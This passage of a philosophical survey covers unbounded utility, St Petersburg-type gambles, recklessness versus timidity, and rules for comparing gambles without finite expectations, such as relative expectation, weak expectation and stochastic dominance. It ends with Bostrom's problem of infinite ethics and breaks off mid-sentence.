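Joyce's point about replaying the gamble implies that the agent will swap whatever A pays, because B is worth more than any finite prize even after the $100 charge. The agent therefore knows in advance that if it hears the result, it will end up with B and pay $100. But before it hears the result, A and B are equally good, so it would prefer to keep A and pay nothing.

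An agent that plans ahead would therefore pay $50 to avoid hearing the result and receiving the offer. It would then be $50 worse off than if it had listened for free and refused the swap. It would also have to reject good advice. Suppose a friend with the same values and beliefs has seen the result and recommends swapping. The agent knows the friend would recommend this whatever the result, yet it still prefers A to B with a $100 charge.

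This cannot happen with a gamble that has a finite expected utility, because at least one of its outcomes must be as good as the gamble itself. An agent with bounded utility will therefore never be certain in advance that it will want to swap.

One reply is that the agent could decide in advance to refuse the swap and keep to that decision. Russell and Isaacs think this gives up on using decision theory to guide each choice. Another reply is that the agent at different times is like different players in a game, who may each choose rationally and still produce a bad result together. This may be right, but it would also weaken the same argument for the ordinary sure-thing principle, which covers finite cases.

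It is also hard to imagine anyone making such an offer, because they would need a real St Petersburg gamble, and reporting its result could take longer than any fixed time limit. This makes the argument less worrying in practice, although principles of rationality are usually meant to cover hypothetical cases too.

A better reply is that principles developed for finite cases may need exceptions. If a gamble is better than any of its possible results, learning the result is always bad news, so we should not expect the usual rules about information to apply. Russell and Isaacs answer that the usual arguments for those rules do not depend on the number of possible results. Even someone who looks out of a window has no finite list of everything they might see. This is a difficulty for anyone who accepts the arguments only in finite cases, but it does not prove that the exception is mistaken.

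Even countable independence requires only what Russell and Isaacs call limitedness, not bounded utility in the ordinary sense. Limitedness rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. In their example, Maggie prefers any increase in her chance of visiting an aquarium to any increase in her chance of visiting a park, and considers the park only to break ties. For her, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, but the list of outcomes ends there, so her preferences satisfy limitedness. Like Lehmann's reply to Aumann, this example allows an infinitely good outcome but not an endless series of better ones.

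### Restricting the gambles instead

All these arguments except Aumann's use gambles with infinite or undefined expected utility. The main reply is that these gambles cause the problems, not unbounded utility itself. An agent could therefore keep an unbounded utility function and rank only the prospects for which it is integrable, meaning that the probability-weighted sum of the absolute values of the utilities is finite.

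This still leaves a large set of prospects, including some with infinitely many outcomes, such as a gamble that gives utility n with probability 1/2ⁿ. An even chance of two prospects in the set is also in the set. A prospect in the set also stays in it when the agent updates on learning something that had a positive probability. For example, if that probability was 1/10, updating can multiply the expected absolute utility by at most ten. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms need only finite mixtures, so they can apply to this set.

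The set does not include every infinite mixture of its members. For each n, getting utility 2ⁿ for certain is an acceptable prospect. But if an agent thinks it will get one of these utilities, and assigns probability 1/2ⁿ to each, it faces a St Petersburg gamble, which the set excludes. Someone who restricts the set therefore has to explain why a rational agent couldn't have these beliefs.

De Blanc's theorems show how difficult this is for an agent with an algorithmic prior. If its utility function is computable and unbounded, the restriction excludes every untested act in the 2007 model. Under a similar condition on utility, it excludes every policy in the 2009 model. Such an agent would have nothing left to choose between. Unbounded utility can therefore be consistent, but the restriction makes it workable only for an agent with a different prior.

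A stricter rule would allow only prospects with finitely many outcomes. This also avoids the contradictions, but it is hard to justify if we can keep thinking of larger possible universes. We might say that each decision has finitely many outcomes, even though there are infinitely many possible decisions. Christiano replies that parents' choices could affect what their child does in each of those decisions, so the parents' choice would have infinitely many possible outcomes.

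### Lives in distant galaxies

The costs of a bound are easiest to see with an example. Let the utility of a universe with n good lives be

u(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/N),

where N is some large number. A universe with N good lives has utility 1/2, one with 2N has 3/4, and no universe reaches 1. Adding N lives to an empty universe raises utility by 1/2. Adding them to a universe that already has 50N lives raises it by only 2⁻⁵¹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The value of creating the same number of equally good lives falls by a factor of about a quadrillion because of people who may live in other galaxies.

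With this function, a known number of distant lives does not affect choices that involve only creating lives, because it reduces the utility each option adds by the same factor. But suppose that keeping a promise always adds 10⁻¹² to utility. The agent should then break the promise in order to create N lives if the distant galaxies are empty, but keep it if they contain 50N people.

Uncertainty about distant lives can also affect a choice. Suppose the other galaxies are equally likely to contain nobody or 50N people. One act would create N lives if they contain nobody, and another would create 1,000N lives if they contain 50N people. The first raises expected utility by 1/4, and the second by less than 2⁻⁵¹. The second act would remain worse however many lives it created, even though both acts have the same chance of succeeding.

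With other bounded functions, even a known number of distant lives is relevant to choices in which only lives are at stake. If u(n) = n/(n + N) and there are no distant lives, adding N lives for certain is better than a 60 per cent chance of adding 3N. If there are 9N lives elsewhere, the gamble is better. Derek Parfit objected to average utilitarianism on similar grounds, saying that research into ancient Egypt could not be relevant to whether we should have children.

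### The devil's trades

An agent with unbounded utility faces problems even with simple finite gambles, so objecting to the consequences of a bound is not enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps making similar offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

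| Trades accepted | Years if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 7,000 | 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.0009 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade seems worth making, since it offers ten times as many years for a tiny extra risk. After 7,000 trades, however, the person has less than one chance in 1,000 of living another day. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such prospects must have at least one of three unattractive properties:

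- Recklessness: for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, however small, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a slight reduction in probability, there are some payoff and probability for which no larger finite payoff would compensate for such a reduction.
- Intransitivity: for some prospects A, B and C, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

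If a theory is not timid, we can always compensate for a slight reduction in the chance of winning by making the prize larger. A finite number of slight reductions can bring the chance from certainty down to any positive probability, however small. If betterness is also transitive, that small chance of a much larger prize must be better than the original certain prize, so the theory is reckless. Kosonen and others call almost the same property fanaticism.

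An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless about a good if the utility of that good has no upper limit, and timid if it has one. For example, if the utility of t extra years is 1 − 2^(−t/100), the dying person should take the first three trades and refuse the fourth. A thousand years is within a thousandth of the maximum utility, so the chance of 10,000 years does not justify the extra risk.

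Ordinary risk aversion is not enough to avoid recklessness. An agent with a square root utility function is risk-averse, but the function is unbounded, so a large enough prize can still compensate for any reduction in probability. Lara Buchak's theory replaces each probability with a weight that reflects the agent's attitude to risk. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that follows this theory is still reckless if it has unbounded utility and gives a positive weight to every positive probability.

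Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity, which many people would prefer, has worse consequences than refusing one of the devil's trades. Suppose a raffle has a 0.1 chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. We could redesign the machine to save 10,000 lives, but it would then have a 1 per cent chance of failing and saving only 999. This seems a clear improvement, since the new machine is 99 times as likely to save 9,000 extra people as to save one fewer.

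We can keep making the same change. Each time, the machine saves ten times as many people when it works and one fewer when it fails. After 1,000 changes, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 0.1 to 0.099. A timid theory might imply that no increase in the number saved can compensate for this reduction. If betterness is transitive, the theory must then also imply that at least one change was not an improvement, even though each change sacrifices one life with probability 0.001 to save at least 9,000 more with probability 0.099.

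They also show that the dependence on distant lives is not limited to the functions above. In the next table, n lives will exist in another galaxy in the first state, whatever the agent does. The probability q is less than a trillionth of p, and M is a trillion times n.

| | State with probability p | State with probability q | Any other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | n | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | n | n | 0 |
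| Act C | n + M | 0 | 0 |

Suppose act B creates n lives with probability q, while act C creates a trillion times as many with more than a trillion times the probability. C seems obviously better. But the chance that there are any lives at all, including those the agent can't affect, is p + q under B and only p under C. For some numbers like these, timidity implies that C is not better. It would not imply this if we could ignore the lives that the agent can't affect.

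A lower bound on utility has similar drawbacks. Once there is enough suffering, any further amount would make almost no difference to utility. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible, because each additional bad life seems just as bad as the one before.

### Changing values to make the sums finite

Toby Ord objects that a bound changes our values in finite cases to solve a problem about infinite ones. Someone may think that saving a million lives is exactly a million times as important as saving one, and that the same proportion holds for any number. An unbounded utility function can represent this view, but any bounded function must depart from it at some finite number of lives. Ord prefers to keep the original values and develop a way to compare the resulting infinities.

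A defender of bounded utility can reply that utility need not measure how good an outcome is. We can let the value of a universe rise without limit and apply a bounded, increasing function to that value when deciding what risks to take. This would not change the ranking of outcomes that are certain, so one more life would always be an improvement. But it would change the ranking of some finite gambles, so it answers only part of Ord's complaint.

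The change could be extremely small in ordinary cases. If N is 10³⁰ in u(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/N), saving ten billion people in an otherwise empty universe is worth ten billion times as much as saving one, to within about four parts in 10²¹, a difference too small to affect any practical decision.

However, a high bound still permits conclusions that people often adopt a bound to avoid. Kosonen describes a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. With N equal to 10³⁰, supporting it is still worth almost ten times as much as saving one person for certain. With a much lower bound, saving the one person would be worth more, but the utility of helping more people would also level off sooner. It is hard to see how to choose the bound without first knowing which long-shot gambles we should accept.

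Rejecting a bound doesn't always let an agent ignore distant lives either. Kosonen presents an example from Jeffrey Russell in which a St Petersburg game with a single dime determines how many happy lives each of two planets gets. If the dime first lands heads on toss n, each planet gets 2ⁿ happy lives. In an alternative version, we also toss a penny to choose one planet. That planet gets one happy life and the other gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

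For each planet alone, the alternative gives a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. This is the original game with every prize reduced by one, so it is worse. If we can always ignore what happens on the other planet, switching both planets to the alternative must make things worse overall. Yet the two arrangements produce the same total, 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives, however the coins land.

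An agent with unbounded utility could avoid this contradiction by ignoring distant lives only when their number is statistically independent of the prospects it is comparing. This weaker rule doesn't apply to the two planets, because their results depend on the same coins. Kosonen suggests that the rule may be justified because it keeps as much of the original principle as possible. But a defender of bounded utility can also restrict the principle, for example by applying it only to choices without risk, where adding distant lives never changes which outcome has more lives.

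## Comparing gambles without finite expectations

An agent can prefer the Altadena game to the Pasadena game without knowing what either is worth, because Altadena pays 1 more however the coin lands. Several philosophers have built on this idea. They keep utility unbounded, allow gambles without finite expectations, and look for a rule that compares such gambles directly.

### Expected differences

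In 2008, Colyvan proposed subtracting first and adding up afterwards. For each state of the world s, such as each possible series of tosses, we take the difference between what gambles A and B pay and weight it by the state's probability:

RE(A, B) = Σ p(s) × (A(s) − B(s))

A is better than B if this relative expectation is positive. If both gambles have finite expected utilities, the relative expectation is the difference between those expected utilities, so the rule agrees with standard expected utility theory.

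The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every state, so its relative expectation is 1. The same is true of the St Petersburg game with 1 added to every prize, relative to the original. The rule also applies to the altered Petrograd game, which pays 1 less than St Petersburg if the first heads comes on toss 100 and 1 more otherwise. Its relative expectation is 1 − 2⁻⁹⁹, so it is better than St Petersburg.

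To compare the St Petersburg gamble with half a chance of it, suppose an extra coin flip decides whether the holder of the half chance gets the prize. The difference in payoff is then zero half the time and the whole prize otherwise, so the expected difference is ½ + ½ + ½ + … This sum is infinite, but it has no negative terms, so the full gamble is clearly better.

The rule cannot compare the Pasadena game with a sure payment, because the expected gains and expected losses are both still infinite after subtracting a constant. It can also fail when two gambles use different coins. Suppose a dime determines the St Petersburg prize and a penny determines the prize in the version with 1 added. The dime's prize is far larger in some states and the penny's is far larger in others, so the relative expectation is undefined, even though each gamble has the same probability of each prize as when both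 used one coin.

The version of the rule in *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) avoids this problem by letting us match the states of the two gambles in any way that preserves each gamble's probabilities, so we can treat both gambles as if they used the dime. This assumes stochastic equivalence, the principle that two gambles are equally good if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities.

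### The average over many plays

Easwaran's weak expectation assigns values to some gambles individually, without matching their states with those of other gambles. A gamble's weak expectation is the number v, if one exists, to which the average payoff of n independent plays converges in probability as n grows. That is, for every ε > 0, the probability that the average differs from v by more than ε tends to 0.

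A gamble must meet two conditions to have a weak expectation. First, if we leave out all payoffs above t or below −t and calculate the expected utility of the rest, the result must approach a number v as t grows. This v is the weak expectation. Second, t times the probability of a payoff larger than t in size must tend to 0 as t grows.

The Pasadena game passes both tests. Its truncated expectation approaches ln 2, and the product in the second test is at most about 2/n, because the chance of needing at least n tosses is 2/2ⁿ and the payoff on toss n has size 2ⁿ/n. Altadena's weak expectation is ln 2 + 1, or about 1.69, so Altadena is better than Pasadena by 1. The St Petersburg gamble fails both tests because its truncated expectation grows without limit and the product keeps moving between 1 and 2, so weak expectation cannot rank either of the St Petersburg pairs.

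Some gambles that closely resemble the Pasadena game have no weak expectation. In Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, outcome n has probability 1/(n² + n) and pays n + 1, with a minus sign when n is even. The terms of its expected utility again form the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, but large payoffs are too likely for a weak expectation to exist. Goodsell shows that under another rule, which first cancels gains against equally likely losses of the same size, the game is worth ln 2.

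### Lauwers and Vallentyne's combination

In *Decision Theory Without Finite Standard Expected Value* (2016), Lauwers and Vallentyne combine and extend these two proposals. The core of the combination is to take the state-by-state difference between two gambles, D(s) = A(s) − B(s), and calculate its weak expectation:

WRE(A, B) = the limit, as t grows, of Σ p(s) × D(s) over the states where |D(s)| ≤ t,

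provided that t × P(|D| > t) tends to 0.

Taking the weak expectation of the difference between two gambles ranks some pairs that neither weak expectation nor relative expectation can rank alone. Suppose gamble A pays the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff from the same tosses, and gamble B pays only the St Petersburg prize. A has no weak expectation, and the relative expectation is undefined because the difference is the Pasadena game. But the Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, so A is better. This method does not rank the St Petersburg game above a 50% chance of playing it, because the difference is the whole prize half the time and so has neither a finite expectation nor a weak expectation.

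How two gambles compare may still depend on how their states are matched. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, compares an ordinary St Petersburg gamble with one that ignores the first toss and starts counting from the second. Both gambles have the same probability of each payoff. Suppose we learn that the first heads after the opening toss took n further tosses. The gamble that ignores the opening toss pays 2ⁿ. The ordinary gamble pays 2 if the opening toss was heads and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it was tails, for an average of 2ⁿ + 1. The ordinary gamble therefore looks better by 1 whatever n is.

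We must give up either stochastic equivalence or the inference from "better given every n" to "better". Lauwers and Vallentyne reject stochastic equivalence for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Goodsell keeps it and rejects the inference, a principle close to Russell and Isaacs's countable independence. Giving up the inference seems the smaller loss, since it is hard to believe that a player should care which toss the counting starts from.

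### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance requires no sums at all. Gamble A dominates gamble B if

P(A ≥ u) ≥ P(B ≥ u) for every utility level u,

and the inequality is strict for at least one level. A is then better.

Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* explains stochastic dominance with a pack of cards. One gamble gives Lottie a scooter if she draws a red card, and another gives her the scooter only if she draws a club. The red-card gamble does worse when the card is a club. But a gamble that wins on a diamond is exactly as likely to win as the club gamble, and the red-card gamble never does worse than the diamond gamble. The rule combines stochastic equivalence with the principle that a gamble certain to turn out at least as well is at least as good. When utilities are real numbers, a theorem guarantees that whenever gamble A dominates gamble B, their states can be matched so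 that A never yields less utility than B.

Russell shows that the usual definition of stochastic dominance goes wrong when some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose one café always has good coffee and a calm atmosphere but is closed a third of the time. Another is always open, but it has only good coffee a third of the time, only calm a third of the time, and both the rest of the time. If coffee and calm are incomparable, the first café dominates the second under the usual definition, because for any given outcome it is at least as likely to provide something at least as good. Yet a customer who badly wants at least one of the two should choose the second. Russell fixes the definition by also comparing the chances of reaching sets of outcomes, such as "coffee or calm", which the first café provides with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1.

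The next table applies the rules to the three pairs, with both gambles in each pair depending on the same tosses.

| Rule | St Petersburg plus 1, against St Petersburg | St Petersburg, against half a chance of it | Altadena, against Pasadena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | tie at ∞ | tie at ∞ | no ranking |
| Relative expectation | better by 1 | better, by an infinite amount | better by 1 |
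| Weak expectation | no ranking | no ranking | better by 1 |
| Weak expectation of the difference | better by 1 | no ranking | better by 1 |
| Stochastic dominance | better | better | better |

Dominance gives the right answer in every column, and would do so even if the coins were separate. But it leaves many other pairs of gambles unranked. It cannot rank the altered Petrograd game above St Petersburg. It cannot even rank St Petersburg above a sure 3, because St Petersburg has a one-half chance of paying only 2.

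### Dominance with ordinary expected utility

Goodsell fills many of these gaps by adding dominance to familiar axioms, including independence and a complete ranking of all gambles. The theory, later published in *Decision theory unbound* (2024), implies the ordinary expected utility rule for gambles with finitely many outcomes. It ranks the St Petersburg gamble above a guaranteed utility of 3 because the gamble dominates its ten-toss version, which has an expected utility of 10.

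To prove that the axioms are consistent, Goodsell first replaces every utility above t with t and every utility below −t with −t, which makes all expectations finite. One gamble is at least as good as another if its truncated expectation is at least as high for all sufficiently large t. This ordering satisfies every axiom except completeness. Goodsell then extends it to every pair of gambles, but Luc Lauwers showed that such an extension requires non-constructive methods, which some mathematicians reject.

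The axioms do not imply the expected utility rule for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, even when the expectation is finite. If a gamble pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ, its expected utility is 2, but every truncated expectation is less than 2. The ordering in the proof therefore ranks the gamble below a guaranteed payoff of 2. Goodsell doubts that we should require the rule here, because the natural argument for it again adds up infinitely many comparisons.

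The later *Symmetries of Value* adds the principle that multiplying all utilities by −1 reverses every ranking, while adding a constant to them all or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves every ranking unchanged. Suppose a gamble pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Half the time it pays −2, and otherwise it is the same gamble with every payoff multiplied by −2. If the gamble were better than a sure −1/2, the multiplied version would be worse than a sure 1. The original would then be worse than an even chance of −2 and 1, which is worth −1/2, contradicting the assumption. The same argument shows that it can't be worse than −1/2, so it is worth exactly −1/2.

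With a further continuity axiom, Goodsell derives Colyvan's rule and a value of ln 2 for the Pasadena game. This derivation supports both better than the intuitive results they give in particular cases, though someone who doubts that every pair of gambles can be compared can resist the argument.

### Background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) goes further and proposes dominance as a general decision theory. Dominance doesn't rank some simple gambles when they are considered in isolation, which makes the theory seem far too weak. For example, neither 1 for certain nor an even chance of 3 or nothing dominates the other, because the first is more likely to yield at least 1 and the second is more likely to yield at least 3. But the agent is usually also uncertain how much value exists elsewhere, and including that uncertainty can make one option dominate.

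Suppose the value of everything the agent cannot affect is an integer, B, which is independent of the agent's choice. Zero is the most likely value of B, and each step further from zero, up or down, is 1 per cent less likely than the last.

For any target t, both options bring the total to at least t if B is already at least t. The sure unit also reaches t if B is t − 1, while the gamble reaches it half the time if B is t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. These three values are almost equally likely, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching t by about one and a half times as much as the sure unit does. The gamble is more likely to reach any given target, and therefore dominates.

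With the same background, not every long shot dominates the sure unit. Consider a chance p of a vast prize, and a target total of 1. The sure unit turns a miss into a success if B is 0, which has a probability of about 0.005. The long shot does so only if it wins and B is 0 or less, which has a probability of at most about 0.5p. The long shot therefore cannot dominate the sure unit if p is below 1 in 100, however large the prize. If each step away from zero made B less likely by only one part in a million, this threshold would be 1 in a million.

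Tarsney hopes in this way to keep most of the plausible implications of expected utility theory without accepting its implications for Pascal's mugging. But the right choice then depends on how uncertain the agent is about distant galaxies, which is also a common complaint about bounded utility.

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to say that neither option is rationally better whenever neither dominates, and would use dominance only when expected values fail. That is a reasonable objection to dominance as a complete theory. But any chance of a St Petersburg gamble makes expected values fail, so an agent that never rules one out would always have to rely on dominance.

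### The same chances for every person

Dominance also conflicts with attractive principles about people's welfare. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, derives a contradiction from dominance and anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in both and, if they exist, the same chance of having each level of welfare.

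Suppose a coin is tossed until it first lands heads, on toss n, and there are two endless lists of possible people, one for Jupiter and one for Saturn, all of whom would have equally happy lives. Under the first prospect, a second coin toss determines which planet is populated, and the first 2ⁿ people on that planet's list exist. Under the second prospect, the second toss determines whether the first 2ⁿ people on both lists exist or nobody does. Each possible person has the same chance of existing under both prospects, so anteriority implies that the prospects are equally good.

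| Probability | People created under the first prospect | People created under the other prospect |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ if n > 1 |

If it does not matter which people exist, only these numbers are relevant. The prospects differ only in that the first has a one-half chance of creating two people where the other creates nobody. The first prospect dominates if adding two happy people makes the world better, and the other dominates if their lives would be terrible. Either way, the prospects are not equally good. The argument uses neither an infinite population nor an infinitely good life.

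A variant needs only two people, Ann and Bob, but their welfare must have no upper limit. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, on toss n. In the first prospect, Ann and Bob each get 2ⁿ. In the second, another fair coin decides which of them gets 2 and which gets 2ⁿ⁺¹. Total welfare is 2ⁿ⁺¹ in the first prospect and 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 in the second. Anyone who ranks finite worlds by total welfare and accepts dominance must therefore prefer the second, even though each person has the same chance of each welfare level in both.

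Russell's two-planet example, which Kosonen discusses, leads to a related result about separability, the principle that we can ignore whatever our choice does not affect. An impartial agent with unbounded utility who always follows this principle must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

There are several ways out:

- Reject anteriority, as Goodsell does, and keep a version for prospects in which only finitely many people could exist. That version is consistent with the other principles in the proof, but Ann and Bob show that it still conflicts with adding up welfare.
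- Reject separability and accept that events on Saturn can affect the right choice on Jupiter even if the planets never interact.
- Reject impartiality and let the identity of the people who exist matter.
- Reject dominance, for example by denying stochastic equivalence, which the proof uses when it combines or divides outcomes.
- Limit utility or the possible gambles so that the cases cannot arise.

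*Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* argues that the first three options abandon the principles that support utilitarianism, and that bounding utility also undermines the arguments for utilitarianism. This conclusion is too strong if the principles can be justified independently in finite cases, but a defender needs to supply that justification. An argument such as "nobody's chances have changed, so nothing has got better or worse" would support anteriority in all cases, so it must be mistaken if dominance is true.

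The conflict also weakens the objection that bounded utility makes distant lives relevant to our choices. Goodsell points out that even for an agent with unbounded utility, research into ancient Egypt (Parfit's example) could be relevant to whether we should have children, if the same coins determined how many people came into existence then and how many will now.

### Two untested acts in de Blanc's model

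None of these works applies its rule to de Blanc's 2007 agent, so what follows is original analysis, not a published result. Let a and b be two acts that the agent has not tested, and suppose that utility is computable, unbounded and never negative. Treating each hypothesis f as a state, the relative expectation is

Σ p(f) × (U(f(a)) − U(f(b))).

The sum of p(f) × (U(f(a)) − U(f(b))) over all hypotheses f has a finite value in every order of addition only if the sum of p(f) × |U(f(a)) − U(f(b))| is finite. So the difference between the two payoffs must stay small relative to 1/p(f) as the hypotheses become less probable. For example, if hypothesis n has probability 1/2ⁿ and the payoffs never differ by more than 1.5ⁿ, the sum of the absolute terms is at most 3/4 + 9/16 + 27/64 + …, which is 3.

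De Blanc's assumptions do not ensure that the relative expectation is defined. Under hypotheses that favour a, the modified version of de Blanc's proof for two acts gives infinitely many terms of at least 1. Exchanging a and b gives infinitely many terms of at most −1. The gains and losses both diverge, so the relative expectation is undefined.

Weak expectation also fails, because it requires t times the probability of a utility above t to tend to 0 as t grows. De Blanc's proof supplies hypotheses with ever larger utilities u and probabilities of at least 1/u, so this product is nearly 1 or more whenever t is just below such a u. The same is true of the differences between a and b, so combining the two rules does not help.

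Stochastic dominance can rank the two acts under some priors. We can construct such a prior by pairing each hypothesis with the one that swaps its outputs for a and b, and giving both the average of their original probabilities. Every hypothesis still has a positive probability with a computable lower bound, and a and b now have the same chance of reaching each utility. Act a then dominates b if we move a little probability from one hypothesis to another that predicts a slightly better result for a and the same result for b.

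This ranking depends on a symmetry that de Blanc's assumptions do not require. Under an algorithmic prior, act a may be more likely than act b to exceed one vast utility but less likely to exceed another, in which case neither dominates. Goodsell allows other ways of matching states, but this helps only if the two acts' chances of exceeding each utility are close enough for the total difference to be finite. De Blanc's assumptions do not ensure this either.

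Goodsell's axioms do rank any untested act above a tested act with a known utility of 5, as ordinary expected utility does. This is because the untested act dominates gambles with finitely many outcomes and expected utilities as high as we like.

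## Bostrom's problem: finite acts in an infinite universe

In most of the gambles so far, every possible outcome has a finite value that a rule for comparing gambles can use. If the universe is infinite, the outcomes may have no finite value. Bostrom argues that classical utilitarianism and many other theories would then imply that preventing a holocaust and causing one are equally good. He first circulated the argument in 2003 and published the final version in 2011.

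The argument has five premises:

1. The universe contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones.
2. The value of the universe is the sum of the values of the lives in it.
3. Whatever a person does, they can add or remove only a finite amount of good or bad.
4. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total, or subtracting it, leaves the total unchanged.
5. One act is better than another only if it leads to a more valuable universe.

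The fourth premise comes from cardinal arithmetic, which mathematicians use to compare the sizes of infinite collections. Suppose we number infinitely many happy people 1, 2, 3 and so on. If another happy person is born, we can give the newcomer number 1 and move everyone else up by one. We are still using the same numbers, so the collection is no larger. Removing a million people doesn't make it smaller either.

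With infinitely many good and bad lives, the net total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The argument also works if we total the good and the bad separately. No human act changes either total, so no act is better than any other.

The argument also threatens theories that give extra weight to the worst off, since a weighted infinite total is just as hard to change. If a theory combines a general duty to do good with duties to keep promises and care for family, only the general duty would stop giving guidance.

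### Is the universe infinite?

Cosmologists do not know whether the universe is infinite. In the standard Big Bang model, space can be closed, flat or open, depending on how it curves. If space is flat or open and has the simplest overall shape, it is infinite at every moment. Bostrom wrote that the data suggested a flat or open universe, and concluded that the universe was probably infinite. The part we can observe is finite whether or not the whole universe is.

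Observations of this part cannot fully settle the question. A closed universe would look flat to us if it were large enough, just as a small field looks flat on a round planet. Flat space could also be finite if it wrapped around, so that someone travelling in a straight line eventually returned to their starting point.

Knutzen's more recent *Every History* is more cautious than Bostrom's discussion. It says that several models physicists take seriously imply an infinite universe, but calls the hypotheses "somewhat speculative". In one model, space goes on forever with matter spread evenly through it. In another, a process called inflation keeps producing new regions, or bubbles, each infinite.

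An infinite space does not guarantee infinitely many people. If each of infinitely many planets independently has at least a one in 10³⁰ chance of producing people, infinitely many will produce them with probability 1. But if the chances on successive planets were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expected number of inhabited planets would be one. The first premise therefore depends on the assumption that distant regions are broadly like ours, which is reasonable but impossible to check directly.

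The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics does not clearly support the premise. In this interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Bostrom thinks we should probably weight each branch by a quantity that physics assigns to it, and these weights add up to 1. Infinitely many branches could then have a finite total value.

Cosmology gives better support to the third premise. The effects of our actions can't travel faster than light, and the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Even if the universe is infinite, the part we can affect is probably finite.

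### Why a small chance is enough

Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the universe is finite and can choose whether to save a child. The expected value of each act is

0.99 × (its value in a finite universe) + 0.01 × (∞ − ∞).

The last term makes the sum undefined for both acts, and it would do so even if the probability were one in a trillion instead of 0.01. If the infinite universe contained only good lives, both acts would instead have infinite expected value, so they would tie.

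To avoid this, the person would have to give an infinite universe a probability of exactly zero, and then no astronomical discovery could change their mind. The first premise therefore matters much less than it seems to, because a critic who thinks the universe is very probably finite still has to answer the argument.

### Bostrom's classification of the replies

Bostrom separates three rules in a consequentialist theory and considers changing each of them.

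| Rule | Standard version | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation: how to combine values | Add them up | Compare worlds region by region; use value per unit of space and time; use infinite numbers that change when we add 1 |
| Domain: which values to include | Include everything in the universe | Give distant values less weight; include only the changes that an act causes |
| Selection: which act to choose | Maximise expected value | Leave the choice to decision theory; use infinite values first and finite values as a tie-breaker; ignore some possibilities; judge many people's acts together |

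A successful change to the theory must make some acts better than others without letting a tiny chance of an infinite good override everything else. Bostrom also wants it to keep what made the theory attractive and avoid distorting ordinary choices.

How strict these tests are depends on which cases a theory has to handle. Some philosophers reject a theory if it gives a terrible answer in any possible case, while others require only that it give sensible advice in realistic cases. The standard version fails even the weaker test, because anyone who is unsure whether the universe is infinite faces the problem.

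### Averages and value density

The average value per person is finite in many infinite worlds, but a finite act doesn't change it. Suppose we calculate the average for the first N people on some list and take the world's average to be the limit as N grows. If an act makes one person on the list better off by 1 unit, it raises the average for the first N people by at most 1/N. This tends to zero, so the world's average stays the same.

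Value density has the same problem. To calculate it, we take the good minus the bad inside a sphere, divide by the sphere's size, and let the sphere grow. Helping finitely many people adds a fixed amount to the total while the sphere's size grows without limit, so the density does not change. The density is also undefined for many worlds, such as one in which successive locations have values 4, 5, 6, 7 and so on.

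Using density as the value of a world would also make a small good world equal to a vast one that was just as good per unit of space and time. This contradicts the idea that total value matters. Bostrom says a defender of this approach would have to rank every infinite world with positive density above every finite world. Any chance of creating such a world would then outweigh every finite good, which is fanaticism.

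Density also depends on where people are, so moving infinitely many happy people closer together could raise it without making anyone happier. Most utilitarians think that where people live has no moral importance in itself, so using density gives up part of utilitarianism's original appeal. Bostrom makes the same objection to the strongest region-by-region rules and to infinite numbers, although both can allow a finite act to make a moral difference.

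### Discounting distant value

A theory could give less weight to lives that are further away in space or time. Derek Parfit pointed out that discounting by distance would be odd, since nobody thinks we should care less about the effects of our acts with each yard of distance.

Discounting does not reliably give a finite total either, because the values of successive locations could grow as fast as their weights shrink, like the prizes in the St Petersburg gamble. To rule out every such case, the weights would have to fall to zero at some distance, and nothing that happened to anyone beyond it would matter.

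Another kind of discounting gives each additional life less weight the more lives there are elsewhere. This keeps the world's value finite but does not end the paralysis. Under the earlier bounded function, u(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/N), a world with infinitely many good lives has a value of exactly 1, and its value stays at 1 whether someone saves a life or ends a million lives. A bound on the value of the world can therefore solve the problem of divergent gambles without solving Bostrom's problem.

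### Judging acts by the changes they cause

A more natural proposal is to ignore the total and consider only the changes that an act causes. Bostrom imagines an endless line of people whose values alternate between 1 and −1. An agent can raise one person from 1 to 2:

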